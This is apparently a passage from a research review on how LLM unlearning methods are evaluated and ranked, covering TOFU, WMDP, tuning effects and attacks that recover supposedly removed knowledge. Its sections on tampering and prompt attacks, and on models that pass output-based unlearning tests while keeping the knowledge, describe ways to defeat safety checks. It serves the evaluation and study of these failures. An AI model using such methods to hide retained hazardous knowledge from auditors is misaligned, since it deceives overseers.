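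The full leaderboard doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. Of the 20 methods, ELM and SKU leave a working agent on all three base models, while SimNPO, SatImp and SOUL don't on any. For the other 15, the result depends on the base model. Eight methods left a working agent on both Mistral and Qwen, and the tau between their rankings on the two models is 0.21. That number is uncertain because each leaderboard score comes from one seed and 200 forget-set questions, and five of the eight methods have close scores on Qwen, between 0.49 and 0.56. But ELM's rise from sixth to first is too large to dismiss as noise.

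Yu and colleagues also list the methods that keep at least 80% of the retained answers and add at most 20 points of failures. Only ELM qualifies on all three models. On Mistral, however, five of the six qualifying methods, including ELM, leak more of the forget set than the original model does, apparently because the extra training made the model answer more questions from both the forget and retain sets. RMU is the only qualifying method that reduces the leakage on Mistral.

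The calibrated comparison in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* gives another view of the same problem. These are the extraction strengths on the original wording after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors, with the Llama-2-7B results beside those for Phi-1.5:

| Method | Phi-1.5 (rank) | Llama-2-7B (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.296 (1) | 0.703 (6) |
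| KL | 0.377 (2) | 0.095 (1) |
| NPO | 0.377 (3) | 0.110 (2) |
| GradDiff | 0.414 (4) | 0.339 (3) |
| RMU | 0.425 (5) | 0.403 (4) |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.452 (6) | 0.550 (5) |

Gradient ascent falls from first to last, and the other five methods keep their order, so tau is 0.33 with gradient ascent and 1 without it. Gradient ascent alone doesn't explain the low agreement on the other two forget sets. When the methods unlearn 1% of the authors, leaving it out lowers tau from 0.20 to 0. When they unlearn 10%, leaving it out raises tau only from 0.07 to 0.20.

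Yang and colleagues' rankings carry over between base models fairly well, but Wang and colleagues' rankings hardly do. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues tuned each method seven times on TOFU and report the tuning effort for every base model. Wang and colleagues recommend one setting per method for both models, except for RMU. Yu and colleagues gave all methods the same number of passes over the data and mostly the same optimizer settings. A learning rate that is too high for a method on Llama could be about right on Qwen, which would look like an effect of the base model. The studies also differ in their methods and scores, so this explanation is a guess. Retuning K-Bench's 20 methods on each base model could test it.

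In K-Bench, how the knowledge entered the model made almost no difference to scores. Yu and colleagues stored the personal details either in a removable adapter or in the model's main weights. This choice explained 0.1% of the variance in scores across four methods, and the same method ranked first in both cases.

### Another forget set

Rankings can change even between forget sets from the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared three that differ mainly in size. For Phi-1.5, the tau between the rankings on two sets ranges from 0.47 to 0.87. For Llama-2-7B, it is 0.73 between the 1% and 10% sets, but 0.07 between the 1% and 5% sets and 0.33 between the 5% and 10% sets. Size alone can't explain why the rankings on the 5% set differ most, since it is the middle size. Wang and colleagues found this set harder to unlearn than either of the others and concluded that the particular data matter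 too.

All these forget sets simplify the problem, because every TOFU question concerns one author, who is either in the forget set or not. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues examined what happens when a question involves both forget and retain data. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

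In the first test, each prompt joined two TOFU questions. For example, a prompt might ask for the names of an author born in Astana, who is in the forget set, and an author born in Accra, who is not. A model retrained without the first author answers the first half wrongly and the second half correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer either half.

ECO failed differently. It uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set and corrupts them before the model processes them, but it classified this prompt as harmless, so the model gave both names. Over the full set of paired questions, ECO and the refusal-trained model more often refused everything, so their scores on the retain-set halves dropped sharply. Gradient ascent's score, which started lower, hardly changed.

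In the second test, Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, WMDP's utility test, and changed only one incorrect option, chosen at random, to "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material to be unlearned. They removed questions where the new option might be correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better than before, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. RMU's accuracy fell by 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with adversarial training, intended to make it more robust, did worse than chance in every category they tested.

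These tests cover too few methods to provide a new ranking, but they show that a ranking can depend on whether the questions keep forget and retain data separate. In K-Bench, where each question concerns one person, ECO scores 0.91 on Mistral and 0.92 on Qwen, higher than any of the 20 ranked methods. Yu and colleagues told ECO which questions were about the forget set instead of using its classifier. A question about one person from each set has no correct label, so even a perfect classifier of whole questions would not help with it.

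Thaker and colleagues used a filter that does no unlearning. It refuses whenever the question or the model's reply contains the full name of a forget-set author. On TOFU's three forget sets, it refused 100%, 100% and 99.7% of the questions, and it left every retain-set answer intact. It would miss a question that identified a forget-set author only by birthplace if the reply also left out the name.

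For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier in an early version of ECO had learned to use the test's formatting to identify hazardous questions. The harmless questions usually came with a heading such as "college biology", while the hazardous ones never had the word "college". Removing the heading reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 37%.

### Other tuning

An unlearning method's performance depends strongly on its settings. In the audit against retrained models, a higher learning rate reversed a ranking. Comparing methods at the same learning rate can therefore be unfair, because the choice of rate can decide which method wins. Suppose method A scores 0.7 at a low rate and 0.3 at a high one, while method B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A wins if each method uses its best rate, but B wins if both must use the high rate.

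Chew and colleagues conclude from their results on GEMMU, their benchmark for image-and-text models, that proper tuning can change how methods rank. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* says the winning method in their results changed under shared learning rates. It adds that *Deep Unlearn*, an earlier study of image classifiers, also found that comparisons between methods depended on how researchers chose the settings.

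Yang and colleagues provide numbers for language models. After tuning each method, they looked for a better model by blending the original with two unlearned ones, using extraction strength to guide the search. This is a cheap substitute for more tuning, and it works best for the methods that had done worst. These are the results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Tuned (rank) | Blended (rank) |
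|---|---|---|
| BS-T | 8.39 (1) | 8.45 (1) |
| WGA | 8.21 (2) | 8.38 (2) |
| SatImp | 7.93 (3) | 8.07 (3) |
| LUNAR | 7.36 (4) | 7.69 (5) |
| SimNPO | 7.11 (5) | 7.35 (6) |
| NPO | 6.19 (6) | 7.29 (7) |
| GradDiff | 5.64 (7) | 7.78 (4) |

GradDiff moves from last to fourth, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.2. So much of GradDiff's poor result was due to the particular models that tuning produced, even after seven attempts. BS-T stays first here and on the other five base models, so tuning doesn't explain every difference.

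Wang and colleagues give a similar example. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, KL had an extraction strength of 0.28 on the forget set, much worse than GradDiff's 0.10 (lower is better). Temperature scaling, a small change that softens the model's predicted probabilities during training, lowered KL's score to 0.07. With this change, KL still retained less than GradDiff (0.69 against 0.78), so it was not clearly better overall. But a paper introducing a new method could easily apply such a refinement to that method and not to the baselines.

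Errors in code can have the same effect as poor tuning. Yu and colleagues compared the training objectives in their software with the published ones and found a mistake in the UNDIAL function supplied by OpenUnlearning. Tokens that the loss should ignore are marked with −100, but the function treated this as a position near the end of the vocabulary. It therefore lowered the probability of an arbitrary token at every point it should have skipped. A corrected version ranked first on Llama in the 54-run experiment. If the OpenUnlearning leaderboards used the faulty function, UNDIAL's third and seventh places there may be poor evidence of how well the method works.

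Yu and colleagues also couldn't reproduce OpenUnlearning's published forgetting result for SimNPO on TOFU, even though they followed its documented recipe. The published Truth Ratios on the forget set were about 0.00001 and 0.0003, but the reproduction gave 0.52 and 0.57. They found no error in the SimNPO objective, and the release doesn't include the settings behind the published figures, so they don't say who is at fault.

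### The first unlearning competition

The NeurIPS machine learning conference held an unlearning competition in 2023 that drew 1,121 teams, and the organisers later checked how well its ranking held up. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, in which a model estimates people's ages from photographs and some of those people ask for their data to be deleted.

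The organisers measured forgetting by how hard it was to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, they collected the outputs of hundreds of unlearned models and hundreds of retrained ones and looked for the rule that best separated the two groups. If the rule has a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR,

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\},$$

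where $\delta$ is a small constant. With both error rates at 10%, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.2. At 40%, where the groups are hard to tell apart, it is about 0.4. The final score rewards low values and multiplies the result by the model's accuracy relative to retraining.

Computing this properly takes a great deal of training, so the competition took a shortcut and started every unlearning run from the same original model. Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with a new original model for each run, and with several approximations that needed less computation. The ranking of the leading methods was stable across all of these evaluations except the competition's shortcut, which underrated team Fanchuan's entry. That entry adds no random noise, so starting every run from one model probably gave too narrow a range of results.

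Other changes affected the ranking more. An entry called Sebastian had the best forgetting score but lost the most when accuracy was also counted, which is unsurprising because it prunes 99% of the model's weights. Methods with similar gaps in forget-set accuracy, a common measure that takes much less compute, often had very different forgetting scores.

The organisers then moved the methods to FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that they had altered to resemble the original task in size and structure. They tested each method with its old settings and again after light tuning, which tried three values for each of three settings. Only some of the top entries still beat the older methods. Random Label, one of the older methods, outperformed several top entries after light tuning. Sebastian was by far the best with its old settings.

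The top entries had an advantage in the original competition because their designers had repeatedly tuned them to improve their competition scores. Triantafillou and colleagues say that more extensive tuning on FEMNIST could change the ranking again. Their test therefore measures how easily a method can be reused on new data, which is the more practical question for many developers.

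## Agreement between tests of hazardous knowledge

Metrics are harder to check on WMDP than in most of the studies discussed so far, because there is no retrained reference model and researchers did not teach the models the tested facts. The multiple-choice questions are also an indirect measure of a model's ability to help an attacker.

Methods are also harder to rank because the usual target is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. On the biology questions, a guessing model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so two guessing models can easily differ by 2 points. Many methods now score close to 25%, and gaps that small between them don't establish a ranking.

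### Multiple choice and written answers

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* compares twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It sorts them into three families:

- Prediction-based methods push the model's predictions away from the original ones. They are GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO hardened against further training.
- Activation-based methods disturb the model's internal activations. They are RMU, RR and two hardened methods, RMU+LAT and TAR.
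- Refusal-based methods train the model to reject questions or answer like a novice. They are DPO, IDK+AP and ELM.

The order of the families depends on the test. The last two rows leave out the hardened methods.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Prediction-based methods generally forget most, refusal-based methods least |
| Written answers | Prediction-based methods still lead; refusal-based methods vary widely, with DPO the best of them |
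| Forgetting and utility together | Activation-based first, refusal-based second, prediction-based last |
| Relearning on the forget set | Prediction-based methods generally resist best |
| Further training on unrelated data | Activation-based methods can overtake, as RMU does NPO on multiple choice |

The paper gives most scores only as charts, which support these comparisons but not a rank correlation. It prints WMDP scores for two methods, NPO and RMU. Their forget accuracies are practically tied at 0.28 and 0.27, but their MMLU accuracies are 0.46 and 0.60.

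In the written test, the model still sees the four options, along with two worked examples of the answer format, but has to write out its choice. A second model then judges whether the reply implies the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the original model correctly chooses B, and the NPO and RMU models both choose D. When the two unlearned models have to write the answer, NPO's repeats a meaningless string and RMU's produces an ungrammatical phrase. Neither reply implies the correct answer, so both count as forgetting. This scoring favors methods that damage the model's ability to write, and the paper attributes NPO's good result to that damage.

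The families also trained on different text. GPT-4o rewrote the forget texts as questions and answers for the refusal-based methods, while the other methods used the plain text. The difference could matter because *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that WMDP's original texts are difficult to use with methods other than RMU, especially for biology.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored written answers differently and got almost the opposite order. A language-model judge rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it avoided the hazardous content. The table shows these ratings beside the share of multiple-choice questions each model got wrong. Higher numbers are supposed to mean more forgetting on both measures. The base model is Zephyr-7B. PO trains it to say "I don't know", and TRU, Liao and colleagues' own method, trains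 it to refuse and explain why.

| Method | Biology: wrong answers (%) | Biology: judge | Cybersecurity: wrong answers (%) | Cybersecurity: judge | MMLU after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 76.0 | 0.00 | 75.3 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GradDiff | 76.0 | 0.00 | 75.3 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| KL | 75.8 | 0.01 | 75.3 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 73.5 | 0.17 | 75.4 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| WGA | 71.4 | 0.62 | 72.4 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
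| RMU | 68.8 | 2.89 | 71.8 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| TRU | 67.3 | 6.72 | 71.1 | 7.19 | 0.46 |
| PO | 60.7 | 2.34 | 57.3 | 1.92 | 0.32 |

Kendall's tau-b between multiple choice and the judge is −0.85 for biology and −0.44 for cybersecurity (all tau-b values in this section are calculated from the printed scores). But the judge's rating is a poor measure of forgetting. Gradient ascent's gibberish gets 0, even though a row of symbols contains no biology. The original model, which still has the knowledge, gets 0.86 on biology, higher than five of the eight unlearned models. The judge evidently gives high ratings to clear refusals, which TRU trains for. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote TRU's training examples and also graded the replies.

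The entailment test in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* counts gibberish as complete forgetting, while Liao and colleagues' judge counts it as no forgetting. How well multiple-choice and written tests appear to agree therefore depends heavily on how the written test scores a model that outputs gibberish.

### Moving the correct option

Liao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores can depend on where the correct option appears. When they moved the correct answer from A to D on WMDP, GradDiff's share of wrong answers rose from 76.0% to 100%. The 76.0% matches GradDiff's biology score in the table, so they almost certainly used the biology questions.

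They explain that the broken model produces nearly the same output for every question and strongly favors A. The scores are consistent with this explanation. A model that always chose A would get 76.0% wrong if A were correct for 306 of the 1,273 questions, and 100% wrong once the correct answer was never A. The original score was therefore about what guessing would give, and the rise to 100% reflects no additional forgetting.

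The reordering didn't change which methods ranked first. Gradient ascent and GradDiff tied for first before the change and both reached 100% after it, so no other method could pass them. Liao and colleagues tested only three methods this way and don't report a full ranking after the change, so the effect on the lower ranks is unknown.

Preferences for particular answer letters could still change the ranking of other models that have none of the tested knowledge. If A is correct for 24.0% of the questions, at least one other letter must be correct for 25.3% or more. A model that always chose that letter would then score over one percentage point higher than a model that always chose A.

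Rotating the options removes this effect. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does this for questions about images, placing each option once in each position and averaging the results. A model that always chooses A then scores exactly 25%. The paper also records how often the model ranks the correct option last. This is useful because a model that has learned to avoid correct answers would have an accuracy near zero and rank them last far more than 25% of the time.

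Reordering the answer options can also reveal knowledge that survives unlearning, as it did on ScienceQA in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested ten four-option questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 (47.5%) afterwards. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, although ten questions are too few for a precise estimate.

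### Should biology and cybersecurity rank methods alike?

The forget texts for WMDP's biology questions include the papers that the question writers used. The forget texts for its cybersecurity questions are GitHub passages that the designers found by keyword, so these passages may not contain the answers.

Hu and colleagues measured the difference by checking whether any word of seven or more characters in each question's correct answer appeared in the forget texts. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

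Both figures probably overstate the real overlap, because a shared word need not mean shared knowledge. In one cybersecurity match, the word "Downloads" appeared in the texts only as part of web addresses for router software. Hu and colleagues examined five such matches, judged one to be genuine, and estimate from this that the texts teach 10–15% of the cybersecurity answers. That range is too narrow for a sample of five, since one genuine match in five is compatible with anything from almost none of the benchmark to about a third of it. They report no similar inspection for biology. The word-length rule also misses answers made up of short terms.

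Many cybersecurity questions also test a skill more than recall. Of the 2,225 questions Li and colleagues counted, 1,090 are about reviewing machine code, reviewing functions or reading network packets. A model could forget every GitHub passage in the forget set and still work out what a piece of code does.

So there is no reason to expect the two parts to rank methods alike. A method that removes only what the forget texts teach could do well on biology but hardly change the cybersecurity score, while one that disrupts the whole subject could lower both scores. Hu and colleagues report that their own method, SHRED, lowers cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, while RMU lowers it much further but also damages answers that the texts never taught. They have an interest in this explanation because it makes SHRED's weak result look better, but it fits the way the benchmark was built.

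Liao and colleagues' multiple-choice rankings nevertheless agree fairly well across the two parts, with a tau-b of 0.73. Most of this agreement comes from broken models. After biology unlearning, five of the eight methods leave the model with an MMLU score between 0.22 and 0.27, about what guessing would give. The other three (RMU, TRU and PO) rank in the same order on both parts, but two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six.

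### Relearning and unrelated training

The reversal between relearning and unrelated training in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* matters because the two tests give different evidence. Relearning uses the forget set, so without a retrained reference it is hard to separate recovered knowledge from new learning. The unrelated data are mathematics problems, film reviews and sentence-comparison exercises. They contain no hazardous biology, so a rise in accuracy after training on them suggests the model already had the knowledge.

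Prediction-based methods resist relearning better but tend to be worse at resisting training on unrelated data. Part of their resistance to relearning may come from general damage, since a model that has lost much of its ability may be slower to regain it. The paper suggests a similar reason for their resistance to jailbreak prompts, which follows resistance to relearning more closely than it follows resistance to unrelated training.

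Compressing the models to 4 bits per weight also gives mixed results. It barely changes NPO's and RMU's forget accuracies on WMDP, which end at 0.28 and 0.26, but it reverses the methods' ranking on MUSE's novels. NPO's forget-set score there rises from 2.1 to 30.3, while RMU's falls from 24.4 to 8.2. RMU's retain-set score also falls, from 59.6 to 25.8, so much of its apparent improvement probably comes from general damage to the model.

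### How well one attack predicts another

If different attacks all reveal the same remaining knowledge, a model vulnerable to one should tend to be vulnerable to the others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of these, 64 came from eight unlearning methods, each saved at eight stages, and the other was a publicly released model. Five of the paper's 11 attacks change only the prompt. The other six, called tampering attacks, change the model's weights or internal activations.

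The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version of each method. Lower is better, except for the conversation test MT-Bench.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
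| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The three rankings of the eight methods hardly agree:

| Scores compared | Tau-b, all eight | Tau-b, without GradDiff and TAR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack and best prompt attack | +0.33 | +0.14 |
| No attack and best tampering attack | −0.52 | −0.50 |
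| Best prompt attack and best tampering attack | −0.18 | −0.28 |

The second column leaves out the two models that can barely hold a conversation. With eight methods, chance alone would produce a tau of −0.5 or lower about 5% of the time, so the negative value is weak evidence of a real reversal. But it does not support the idea that a lower ordinary WMDP score means less recoverable knowledge. ELM has the lowest accuracy before any attack, and tampering restores its accuracy to the original model's level.

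Including utility doesn't help. Che and colleagues also give each method an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{\text{drop in WMDP accuracy} - \text{drop in utility}}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - 0.25}$$

ELM's accuracy drops by 0.46 and its average utility by about 0.03, which gives a score of $(0.46 - 0.03)/0.45 \approx 0.95$, second to RR's 0.96. The ranking of methods by $S$ has a tau-b of −0.33 with their ranking by resistance to tampering.

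Across all 65 models, success with one prompt attack strongly predicts success with another, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlate more weakly, both with each other and with prompt attacks. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the high correlations between prompt attacks show mainly that similar attacks give consistent results. Agreement between prompt and tampering attacks would be better evidence that both measure a common property.

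Even the high figures should be discounted somewhat, because Che and colleagues measure an attack's success by the rise in accuracy. Models saved early in unlearning have little accuracy to regain under any attack, and models saved later have more, which can make different attacks appear to agree. The best prompt attack also raised the original model's accuracy by 5 points, although nothing had been unlearned. It added no more than 2 points for five of the eight methods in the table, so its results are weak evidence of how much knowledge those models retain.

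Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the differences between models. Three components explain 89% of the variation. That figure may reflect fine-tuning on biology text more than anything all 11 attacks have in common, because the analysis gives more weight to attacks whose effects vary more. If one attack's effects had a standard deviation of 15 points and another's 3, the first would contribute 25 times as much variance. Fine-tuning on biology text produced some of the largest rises, and the first component mainly separates it from the other attacks.

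Tampering is more useful for estimating the worst case. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. A developer can use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might recover, even if it doesn't rank the methods correctly.

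Some of the recovery also can't plausibly be new learning, because very brief training on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Even without a retrained model for comparison, this is good evidence that those methods had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

The two papers appear to disagree about relearning. Che and colleagues' strongest tampering attack raised GradDiff's score to 0.67 and RMU's to 0.57, while *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* reports that GradDiff's family generally resists relearning better than RMU's. Both papers used the same base model and the biology questions. But Che and colleagues report each method's worst result over several attacks, while the other paper uses one relearning set-up, so which method ranks higher may depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for a successful attack.

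### A second test of biology

All these attack results use WMDP's questions. Che and colleagues also gave the models a separate test of hazardous biology knowledge from the UK AI Security Institute. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64, so either score predicts about 41% of the variation in the other.

The agreement between the two tests is moderate evidence that WMDP measures something beyond its own questions, but general damage from unlearning could also explain it. Checking whether both tests correlate more with each other than with MMLU would help separate these explanations.

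Che and colleagues then tested whether attack success on WMDP could predict the part of the Institute's scores that ordinary WMDP accuracy didn't explain. The correlations were weak for all attacks except pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. A method that resists attack on WMDP therefore may not have removed the knowledge tested by another set of biology questions.

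## Proposed sets of metrics and rules for combining them

No metric tested so far meets all of an evaluator's needs. On TOFU, the Truth Ratio is the most faithful metric but not the most robust, and extraction strength can miss partial recoveries. Several groups therefore propose sets of metrics or ways to combine them into one result. A good set should detect small amounts of remaining knowledge, measure knowledge rather than wording, and give the same result when someone attacks the model. The evaluator also needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision.

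### How the rule can decide the winner

Suppose three methods get the invented scores below, where 1 is best. Resistance is the share of forgotten answers that an attack fails to recover.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Resistance | Average | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
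| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A wins on the average, B on the harmonic mean and C on the worst case. If the evaluator instead sets a minimum utility and ranks the methods that meet it by resistance, any of the three can win, depending on the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, all three pass and C wins. With 0.7, C fails and B wins. With 0.8, only A passes. The winner on the average also depends on the weights. If resistance counts for half, B beats A by 0.66 to 0.65.

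Averaging lets a gain on one metric make up for an equal loss on another. That is hard to defend here, since A's excellent utility doesn't help a developer who is worried that an attack recovers 65% of the answers. The harmonic mean limits this compensation but still allows some. The average, the harmonic mean and the worst-case rule all treat 0.60 for utility and 0.60 for resistance as equally good, although the two numbers measure unrelated things.

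Pass-or-fail conditions avoid comparing metrics on different scales, because each condition applies to one metric. K-Bench's eligibility conditions for utility work this way. However, the thresholds are hard to justify, and methods near a threshold pass or fail by chance.

Using the worst score makes most sense when combining results from several attacks that use the same questions. Those scores share a scale, and a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, so a method tested with 20 attacks will look worse than it would with 5. A fair comparison requires testing every method with the same attacks.

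Reporting every metric separately leaves all these choices to the reader. Readers can still rule out a method that another beats on every metric, though this example has no such method. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, GradDiff ties for the best overall score with MIP-Editor, a method designed for image-and-text models. GradDiff forgets the most, but MIP-Editor preserves more utility, and a reader who saw only the overall scores would miss this trade-off.

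### The Unified Quality Score

In the first version of their audit, Khan and colleagues proposed a weighted average with weights taken from data. They correlated five metrics with closeness to the retrained reference across 36 unlearned models. (The paper calls the target a distance, but its reasoning only works for closeness.) If $\rho_i$ is metric $i$'s Spearman correlation, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\max(\rho_i, 0.01)}{\sum_j \max(\rho_j, 0.01)}.$$

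| Metric | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy | +0.484 | 0.656 |
| Membership inference | +0.224 | 0.304 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.051 | 0.014 |
| Activation distance | −0.215 | 0.014 |
| Forget accuracy | −0.418 | 0.014 |

The Unified Quality Score is a weighted sum of the five metrics, each converted so that higher is better. The score barely measures forgetting, since lowering forget accuracy from 100% to 0% adds 0.014, about as much as raising retain accuracy by two percentage points.

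Khan and colleagues defend the weights as derived from the data, but the data probably reflect differences between benchmarks. Forget and retain accuracy both vary far more between the three benchmarks than between methods, so they are positively correlated in the pooled data. Since the score reverses forget accuracy, a positive correlation for retain accuracy almost guarantees a negative one for forget accuracy. The weights may therefore depend mainly on which benchmark's models happened to be closest to their reference.

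First place also depends on a single metric. Gradient ascent ranks first with 0.637 and random labels second with 0.628, although random labels does better on four of the five metrics. The exception is membership inference, whose correlation with closeness is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Without that metric, random labels would rank above gradient ascent whatever weights the other four had.

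Khan and colleagues tried 100 random sets of weights and call the rankings stable, because they had an average Kendall's tau of 0.647, with a standard deviation of 0.262. Four methods make only six pairs, so this average means that about one pair in six changed order. The top two are so close that the change could easily affect the winner. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, gradient ascent beats random labels only about 8% of the time, going by the printed average scores. (The 100 random sets may have stayed closer to the original weights.)

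The score does no better on the other two requirements. Its forget accuracy only checks whether the correct answer appears as a string in the reply, so a model that rewords the answer gets credit for forgetting it. The score also doesn't cover whether attacks can recover the knowledge, because Khan and colleagues had no automatic way to measure it.

They suggest different weights for other purposes, such as half on forget accuracy and half on membership inference when privacy matters most. With those weights, a model that outputs gibberish could get a nearly perfect score.

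### Certifying a model by its worst result

A certificate is a stronger claim than a ranking because it means that a model has forgotten enough, regardless of what other methods achieve. Arslan and Aydemir published ULTRA in 2026 as a standardized certification metric that bases certification on the worst case.

Privacy is a good reason to look beyond the average. If 99 of 100 patients' records leave no trace and one is easy to identify, the average looks excellent but one patient has no protection. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) lists average-case evaluation among the main pitfalls of existing tests, along with incomplete comparisons with retraining.

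But a worst case covers only the tests someone ran, and a model can pass them without forgetting anything. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, demonstrated this with made-up facts and 45 combinations of model and random seed. They built challenge models by subtracting 10 from the logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) of the forget-set answers, which divides the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that used only its outputs.

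Comparing models with a retrained reference doesn't solve this if the comparison uses only the facts that the unlearning method trained on. Yang and Yeung found that models that passed such a comparison still retained other facts from the forget set. On those facts, these models differed from a model that had never learned them by 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17 in probability.

A mathematical proof is a stronger certificate than a record of passed tests. Some unlearning algorithms provably produce models that are almost indistinguishable from models retrained without the removed data, a property called certified removal. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) shows that this property limits how well any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, can infer which data the algorithm removed. The standard methods for language models, such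 as NPO and RMU, have no such proof, so a certificate for them can only list the tests they passed.

### Sampling many answers

Evaluators usually take one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Chatbots normally sample from the likely tokens instead, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when someone asks $k$ times. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the scores of $k$ sampled answers, then

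$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right].$$

The scores can come from ROUGE, a language-model judge or an entailment model, which decides whether a reply implies the correct answer. When each reply either leaks the fact, with probability $p$, or doesn't, the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^k$. A fact that appears in 1% of replies has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies. Leak@k is therefore much more sensitive to small amounts of remaining knowledge than scoring a single reply.

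To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers per question and count the number $c$ that leak. They then calculate the chance that a random $k$ of the 200 would include at least one of those:

$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}.$$

This varies less than drawing only $k$ answers, because it uses all 200.

The table gives their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored by entailment and averaged over questions. The last five methods are more recent.

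| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The extra samples hardly change the ranking. Only LoUK and BLUR-NPO swap places between $k = 1$ and $k = 128$, which gives a tau of 0.90 (calculated from the printed scores). Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings also mostly hold under other sampling settings. So an evaluator could rank these methods without the 200 answers, but would need them to decide whether a model leaks.

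The reference reaches 0.622 without having seen the facts, because a model can guess many answers in 128 tries. For example, one MUSE question is about the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. The reference had not been trained on the article, but it gave the correct number, 669, in one of 64 samples. A high Leak@k is therefore evidence of remaining knowledge only if it exceeds the reference's.

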